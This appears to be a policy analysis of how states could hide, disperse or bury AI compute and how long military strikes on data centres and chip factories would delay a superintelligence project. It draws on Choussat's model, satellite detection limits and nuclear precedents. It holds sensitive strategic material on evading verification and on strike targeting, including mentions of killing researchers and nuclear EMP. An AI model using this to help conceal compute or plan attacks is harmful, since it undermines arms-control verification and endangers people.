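A cooling tower on a small building is a clue to a 10,000-chip site, because only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 100-chip site has no such clue, because its cooling would look like the air-conditioning units on 43% of all American commercial buildings.

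Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit, but millions of businesses use as much power as 100 chips. A foreign government would also need the local electricity company's help to see the records, whereas it can photograph a cooling tower from space.

The limit of about 10,000 chips is uncertain because it comes largely from one program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may find smaller clusters, especially with informers, but a state that deliberately hides a cluster may be able to conceal a larger one than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

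Another way to find chips is to follow them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest could probably be traced with more work, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If one owner had gathered all of those in one place, which is very unlikely, the cluster would be comparable to the world's largest data centre.

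Smuggling shows how easily chips can go untracked. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, despite American export controls. The width of that range is evidence of poor tracking. However, the smugglers only had to hide the chips from American officials, and buyers in China could then install them in ordinary commercial data centres. Hiding them from satellites and inspectors as well would be harder.

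A hidden programme would also need a great many small sites. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s (81,000 ÷ 0.07). Matching it would take almost 1,200 hidden sites with 1,000 chips each. If foreign governments had a 1% chance of discovering any given site in a year, they would find about twelve a year, so the programme would almost certainly not stay secret. But destroying those twelve would remove only 1% of the compute.

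### Training one model at many sites

Scattered chips can train a large model only if they work together. In the usual method, each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their changes before starting the next batch.

Inside a data centre, very fast cables carry these changes. The connection between distant sites is a serious obstacle. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes nearly 19 minutes (140 × 8 = 1,120 seconds). If each batch takes ten seconds to process, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

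Distributed training gets round this by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With 500 ten-second steps between exchanges, the same link would hold up training for 19 minutes in every 102. If the sites compressed their changes to a quarter of the size, the chips would be working about 95% of the time.

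Developers have trained models this way, though not the largest ones. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s at a time across three continents. The chips were computing 83% of the time, or 96% when all of them were in the United States. In early 2026 a project called Templar trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, over the ordinary internet.

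Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run needed roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations (6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion). If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them in one building could do this training in about two weeks. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could do it in under 20 minutes.

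Most of that gap is due to a lack of chips, so a government with a large stock could go much further. But copies of a model trained separately diverge, and the combined model usually learns somewhat less from the same amount of computing. In the simplest version of the method, each site also has to hold the whole model. Training a model with a trillion weights takes roughly 16 terabytes of memory, as much as 200 H100s have, so a container with 100 H100s would not have enough.

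Faster private cables would reduce these losses. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several of its own data centres. Introl, a company that sells data-centre services, reports a claim in *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The claim is hard to judge without knowing what the network trained or how large the model was. A state using fast private links between large, visible sites would spread its risk without hiding its compute.

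The protection dispersal gives therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous project needs. Competing with Colossus 2 from hundreds of hidden sites would be slow and awkward. But MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets a much lower limit and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s could reach that in about a month, at a site too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hiding to become even easier as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability.

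Running a trained model is easier to disperse than training one, because separate copies can work without constantly exchanging data. If AI systems did most of a project's research, scattered clusters could do much of that work.

### Burial and the problem of heat

A state could instead keep its chips together and put them underground. The UAE is considering this for some of its data centres, and may put those that hold the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains in the north of the country.

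Companies already run data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, Europe and China. One of the largest is the Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mineral mine in Norway. It has about 120,000 square metres of floor space and, according to its operator, potential for about 200 MW. That would be enough for more than 100,000 H100s, but it is only about a fifth of New Carlisle's present capacity. In south-west China, Tencent has a data centre with about 30,000 square metres of tunnels.

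Removing heat from an underground data centre is harder than finding space for the chips. If 10,000 chips fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, 100,000 would need about 20,000 square metres, a sixth of Lefdal's floor area. But nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a hall deep in rock has nowhere to release it.

An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. With its share of the server around it, the figure is about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 130 MW, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If water carries the heat away and warms by 10°C as it does so, the flow needed is:

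flow = heat ÷ (4.19 kJ per kg per °C × 10°C)

At that rate, absorbing 130,000 kilowatts of heat takes about 3,100 kg of water a second. The table compares 1,000 chips with 100,000. The second row uses Epoch AI's assumption that a data centre needs 20% to 40% more power at its peak than its computing equipment alone, mostly for cooling. The water rows include only heat from the servers.

| | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
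|---|---|---|
| Power for the servers | 1.3 MW | 130 MW |
| Power for the whole site | 1.6–1.8 MW | 156–182 MW |
| Flow of water that warms by 10°C | 31 litres a second | 3,100 litres a second |
| Water evaporated, if cooling towers do all the work | About 46 tonnes a day | About 4,600 tonnes a day |
| Pool that could absorb one day's heat by warming 30°C | About 900 cubic metres | About 90,000 cubic metres |

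An underground site with 1,000 chips would need only modest cooling equipment, which its owner could place on or in an unremarkable building above. With 100,000 chips, the owner would need something like a small river, the sea or a large array of cooling towers. Lefdal uses cold water from the fjord. Storing the heat underground would not work for long, because each day's heat would require enough additional water to fill about 36 Olympic swimming pools.

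Chinese chips would make hiding a site harder. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 at Colossus 2, so a Chinese site has to get rid of roughly two and a half times as much heat for the same computing capacity.

A centrifuge plant is much harder to detect by its power use or heat than a large AI data center. According to Office of Technology Assessment figures, a plant that makes about 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year needs at most 100 kilowatts, which is less power than 100 AI chips use. A site with 100,000 chips uses at least 1,300 times as much power as the plant. It also gives off about five times as much heat as Syria's reactor at Al Kibar would have, and that reactor's cooling pipes were visible to satellites.

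The owner could hide the power supply more easily than the heat. Iraq buried the power lines to its main calutron plant. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might generate substantial power covertly. But a reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a buried site that generated its own 130 MW of electricity would have to get rid of about 390 MW of heat instead of 130.

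A deep site can protect chips from bombs without hiding them. Even the heaviest American bomb cannot reliably reach a hall 80 or 90 metres down, but the site would still depend on power and cooling equipment at or near the surface. An attacker who damaged that equipment could stop the computing without destroying the chips.

A power cut can ruin centrifuges, but computer chips usually survive one. Developers save a training run's progress at intervals, so they would lose only the work done since the last save, provided the saved copy is intact. The attacker might therefore have to keep hitting the surface equipment for as long as it wanted the chips idle.

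### Where the nuclear parallels fail

Each way of protecting compute has a precedent in the nuclear cases, but some work better for chips than they did for uranium and others work worse.

| Evasion | Nuclear precedent | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spread chips over many sites | Iraq planned two calutron plants so that one might survive | Sites enriching uranium can work alone for months; sites training one model have to keep exchanging data |
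| Use ordinary buildings | Syria disguised its reactor as a plain box | A small cluster hardly needs a disguise, but it takes very many to match one large site |
| Bury the site | Iran built Fordow inside a mountain | A large AI site gives off far more heat, but its chips are likelier to survive a power cut |
| Call the work civilian | Iran declared Fordow as a civil plant | Inspectors can measure how far uranium is enriched; the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model |
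| Smuggle in what the state cannot make | German specialists gave Iraq centrifuge designs and parts | Iraq learned to build centrifuges; buying chips does not teach a state to make them |

The difference in the table's last row helps anyone trying to stop an AI project. By Kemp's account, nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. If governments tracked every new chip from the time it left the factory, a hidden project would be limited mainly to chips that were already unaccounted for when tracking began.

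The difficulty of telling what a data centre is used for favours its owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests copying the IAEA's practice of checking a plant against its declared design, which for data centres could reveal hidden rooms full of undeclared chips. Inspectors would still need access to the computing itself to learn what the declared chips were doing.

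AI developers have mostly chosen the arrangement that is easiest to attack, putting vast numbers of chips in a few dozen buildings that are visible in satellite images. In this respect, the largest data centres are more like reactors than centrifuge halls. But developers concentrate chips because it is cheaper and faster, not because the technology requires it, so owners who expected an attack could spread their chips out, giving up some speed for safety.

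The UAE's choice suggests how reluctant they may be to do that. Its first gigawatt is being built beside an air base that Iran has attacked, at a location that Iran has published. Reuters' sources still expect construction there to continue largely as planned, with extra protection against missiles and drones.

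## How long would destroying compute delay an AI project?

An attacker who could hit the largest AI data centres might destroy much of a country's compute within hours. The delay to an AI project would depend on how fast new chips arrived and how much of the project's progress existed elsewhere. Felix Choussat, who writes about AI policy, modelled such attacks and estimated a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no version of his model gave a delay of more than three years.

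### How Choussat's model works

The model calculates how much an attack would delay a country in reaching the amount of compute needed to train a superintelligence or some earlier dangerous system. It counts effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as more chips. If researchers learn to train an equally capable AI system with half the computing, each chip counts as two.

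Choussat takes the growth of the world's chip supply from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and uses Epoch AI's data for each country's share of chips and how those chips are spread across sites. Choussat takes the rate at which training methods improve from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That rate depends on compute because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so an attack also slows their work.

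In the model, China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute, and its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack as the United States closes off some imports, smuggling and remote access. The starting figure may be a little high, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72% in the United States.

Choussat then removes compute in three sizes of attack:

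| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres (50–90% of national compute) or the chip factories | Very little delay from data centres; nearly ten times as much, at its peak, from factories |
| Medium | Data centres and factories together | Not much more delay at the peak, but the attack still works later in the project |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

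The maximal attack works best because the country makes few chips and the attacker destroys most of them once they are installed. Each further loss also sets the project back more, since its research depends more on each chip as fewer remain.

Even the lesser attacks would be very large. Choussat expects several dozen targets across data centres and factories, and some would need several hits because they have separate halls or grid connections. That count may well be too low. Epoch AI's public catalogue covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so an attacker who wanted to destroy 90% of a country's compute would probably also have to find many smaller sites.

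### Why the next chips matter more than the last ones

Some simple arithmetic shows why destroying data centres achieves so little. Suppose a country's installed compute doubles every T months, and call the amount it has on the day of the attack 1. Without an attack it would have 2^(t/T) after t months, so the chips delivered by then would add up to 2^(t/T) − 1. If the attack destroys 90% of the compute but deliveries continue as planned, the country has:

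0.1 + 2^(t/T) − 1

The country's compute gets back to 1 when 2^(t/T) = 1.9, which takes about 0.93T. If the attack also cuts deliveries by 90%, the country has only 0.1 × 2^(t/T), and getting back to 1 takes about 3.3T.

Published estimates of T have risen. In January 2026 Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute in chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This measures new chips, not the whole stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI also reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, a doubling time of just under nine months.

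With T at nine months, the country takes about eight months to regain its old level if the strikes hit only its data centres, and about 30 months if deliveries also fall. With T at seven months, the older rate, recovery takes about six and a half months in the first case and 23 months in the second.

Regaining the old level isn't the same as catching up. Eight months after the attack on data centres, the country would have had 1.9 times as much compute if nobody had attacked it. In the case where deliveries also fell, it would have had ten times as much by the time it got back to where it started. What matters to an attacker is how much later the project gets the compute it needs, and that depends on how far off the project was:

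| When the project would have had enough compute without the attack | Delay if 90% of installed compute is lost | Delay if deliveries fall by 90% | Delay if both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the attack | 8 months | None | 30 months |
| 3 months later | 7 months | 14 months | 30 months |
| 12 months later | 4 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| 24 months later | Under 2 months | 28 months | 30 months |

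After an attack on data centres alone, the country's compute stays below its original path by a fixed amount, 90% of its old stock, which soon becomes small relative to what it has added since. At current growth, about 85% of the compute that exists two years from now will be in chips that have not yet been delivered. Bombing today can affect those chips only if it hits the factories.

A real war would probably delay the victim longer than the example suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered, but they may not come into use until much later. They need buildings with power, and an attacker who destroyed half-built sites and their grid connections could leave new chips in warehouses. Power connections are already a bottleneck in peacetime. The Carnegie Endowment built a financial model of data centres and found that getting power quickly matters more to their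 profits than energy prices or tax breaks.

### Bombing the factories

Choussat points out that the world's most advanced chip factories and the plants that package the chips with their memory number about ten at most. Destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if every other supplier survived. Most of that capacity belongs to TSMC in Taiwan, which mainly supplies American companies. SMIC is the main Chinese producer.

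The owners would struggle to replace the destroyed compute. CNAS (2026) reports that chip manufacturing is becoming the limit on how fast AI companies can expand, and that these companies consistently say they want more compute than the supply chain can deliver.

An attack on factories affects only chips that don't exist yet, so it causes the longest delay when superintelligence is still years away and the project depends on future deliveries. By the time there is solid evidence that AI has become dangerous, most of the chips the project needs may already be installed. The second column of delays in the table falls from 28 months to zero as the project nears its goal.

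This is a problem for any government that wants to wait for a clear provocation. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the "critical capabilities" in *Superintelligence Strategy* include expert-level virology, highly sophisticated cyberattacks and AI research without human involvement. A government that waited until AI could do research without humans would have missed the best time to strike the chip factories. But attacking earlier would mean starting a war over a danger that many of the government's own advisers might not believe in, and if the target was TSMC, the attack would be on a third country's territory.

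China gets many of its best chips from abroad, legally or through smugglers, and TSMC makes most of those. If China bombed Taiwan's factories, it would damage its own AI projects as well as America's.

### Pooling the chips that survive

A country's leading AI project normally has only part of the country's compute, and uses some of that to serve customers. A government could respond to an attack by taking over the surviving chips and giving them to the leading project. Choussat models this by giving the project nine-tenths of the surviving chips and nine-tenths of all later deliveries, to be used only for AI research.

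Suppose the leading company holds 15% of the country's compute and spends 37% of that on serving customers, the starting share in Choussat's model. That leaves about 9.5% of the country's compute for its research (0.15 × 0.63). Now suppose an attack destroys 90% of the country's compute. If the company receives nine-tenths of what remains and stops serving customers, it has 9% of the original total for research, nearly as much as before.

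In Choussat's model, pooling chips in the month of the attack nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. A smaller attack can backfire. If China blockaded Taiwan and frightened Washington into pooling its chips, the leading American project might end up with more compute than it would otherwise have had. Saddam Hussein similarly put more effort into enrichment after losing Osirak, but pooling chips could happen much faster because the chips already exist.

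Pooling may work less well than that. A government can do it only once, and Choussat expects governments to centralise AI anyway as they come to see it as a national security matter. A country that had already pooled its chips before the attack would have no reserve left. The surviving chips would also tend to be in smaller, scattered sites, which are hard to combine for training one large AI model. The delay model measures how much compute is left but barely accounts for whether the chips can work together. Pooling would help more with research that many separate AI systems can do in parallel.

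It would also take chips away from every other business that uses AI, adding to whatever economic damage the attack caused. A government that believed it was in a race for survival would probably accept that.

### What the bombs don't reach

The owner of a trained model can keep copies of the weights wherever it likes. Some of Amazon's customers permanently lost data that they had stored only in the places Iran hit, but an AI developer that expected an attack probably wouldn't make that mistake with its most valuable file. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to, so if China were the attacker, it might have a copy itself.

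An attack therefore leaves the country with the AI it already has, but with only a tenth of its chips left, the country could run only about a tenth as many copies.

The methods survive too, since many are published and researchers know others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most advances in training spread quickly between countries. It also gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. This suggests that losing 90% of its compute would set a country back one to two years, somewhat less than the 30 months in the example above.

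Better methods can shorten the delay. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year (an assumed rate, chosen for simplicity) while the supply of chips keeps growing. Effective compute then doubles about every five months instead of every nine. After an attack that destroys 90% of both installed compute and deliveries, the country returns to its old effective level in about 17 months instead of 30.

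The same assumption also shortens the delay from repeated attacks. If the factories produce a tenth of their planned output and the attacker destroys 90% of that, only 1% of planned deliveries survive. Getting back to the old level would take almost five years with chips alone, but about two and a half years if methods kept improving at the assumed rate. The second estimate is close to the three-year ceiling in Choussat's results, but this is partly luck. The losses would also slow research, so the delay would be longer than this simple calculation suggests.

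The biggest uncertainty in any such estimate is how much research would slow. Losing chips would slow progress a lot if it depends mainly on large experiments, but progress might continue at close to its old speed if it depends mainly on ideas. AI systems that do research themselves make this harder to judge, because they need chips to run but can also find ways to need fewer. Choussat concludes that as long as AI keeps speeding up AI research, states can delay superintelligence by bombing compute but can't prevent it indefinitely. To do more, they would have to attack other targets, for example by killing researchers, though Iran kept its experience with centrifuges despite Israel's killings of scientists.

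Delaney mentions a more extreme option, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics and power grids across a country and set AI back by years. This would avoid having to find dozens of sites, but it would be a nuclear attack on the whole population's electricity supply.

### Is a short delay worth having?

A delay of one or two years might be enough if it came at the right moment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI development under a pause, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Even the eight-month delay from losing data centres is substantial compared with that period, and a 30-month delay would be longer than all of it.

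In the same estimate, developers spend half of their compute on making AI more capable and 5% on safety. A delay that let safety research continue while capabilities stood still could change the outcome. Delaney similarly treats the value of a negotiated slowdown as the chance of learning to control superintelligence in the extra time, multiplied by how good a future shared between the United States and China would be.

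But a strike is a poor way to gain time for safety research. Safety research uses the same chips as capabilities research, so destroying 90% of them would slow both, and a government that had just been bombed would be tempted to use the rest for capabilities. Choussat expects it to move the project into hardened facilities under military or intelligence control and to concentrate on AI that could defeat the attacker. Outside researchers would then be less likely to notice if something was going wrong.

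*Agreements Have a Clock* also notes that installed compute keeps growing during an agreed pause, so the developer reaches each later stage with more of it, and AI systems that are already dangerous stay in use for longer. Waiting reduces the total risk only if what safety researchers learn in the meantime outweighs these effects. A strike at least removes the surplus chips for a while. If it were followed by an agreement that stopped training but not chip deliveries, the surplus would soon return.

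A government worried mainly about a rival's power benefits from a delay only if it can use the time better than the rival can. Choussat thinks China could not gain such an advantage, at least by attacking openly. It would have to hit more targets than the United States would, farther from home and with less ability to reach them, and American retaliation could leave it further behind. China might do better to use the threat of an attack as leverage for mutual inspections. The United States has stronger forces and leads in chips, which would make a strike easier for it to carry out but also means it needs the delay less.

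A short delay is probably most useful as time to negotiate a settlement. The threat of a strike helped lead to North Korea's reactor freeze, which lasted eight years, far longer than any delay in Choussat's model. Two years is long enough to negotiate an agreement on AI, if both governments still want one after a strike.

### Would the prospect of strikes stop anyone from building?

All of these figures assume that the attacked country keeps building at the same pace, which Choussat acknowledges may be wrong. Private companies are paying for most of the expansion, and investors and insurers are reluctant to back buildings that a foreign power has threatened to bomb. CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on AI.

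These investors are sensitive to setbacks much smaller than a missile strike. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay in opening costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If a believable threat raised insurance costs and made lenders cautious, it could slow construction at every site in the country, including those no attacker would ever hit. Deliveries in the worked example would then fall even if nobody bombed a factory, and falling deliveries are what cause the long delays.

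A threat might also deter governments. Delaney argues that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down afterwards, its best course might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. But inspectors can't check a project that a government hides from its rival.

But a state can replace private money with its own. Choussat thinks a government would probably decide that infrastructure worth bombing was also worth paying for, and that a government would accept enormous losses to build superintelligence if it expected dominance as a result. If so, threats would deter investors in commercial data centres but would not stop the government project that most worried the attacker.

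Computing capacity might also become less concentrated, but there is no sign of that so far. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than total capacity is growing now. Companies may never have faced a serious enough threat of strikes to make them spread out, or they may be willing to keep building large sites even if they did.

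Choussat doesn't reject deterrence altogether, and suggests that cyberattacks or economic sanctions might discourage a race with fewer downsides than bombing. Nobody has modelled these options in as much detail as bombing, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds it unclear whether cyberattacks could discourage a race.
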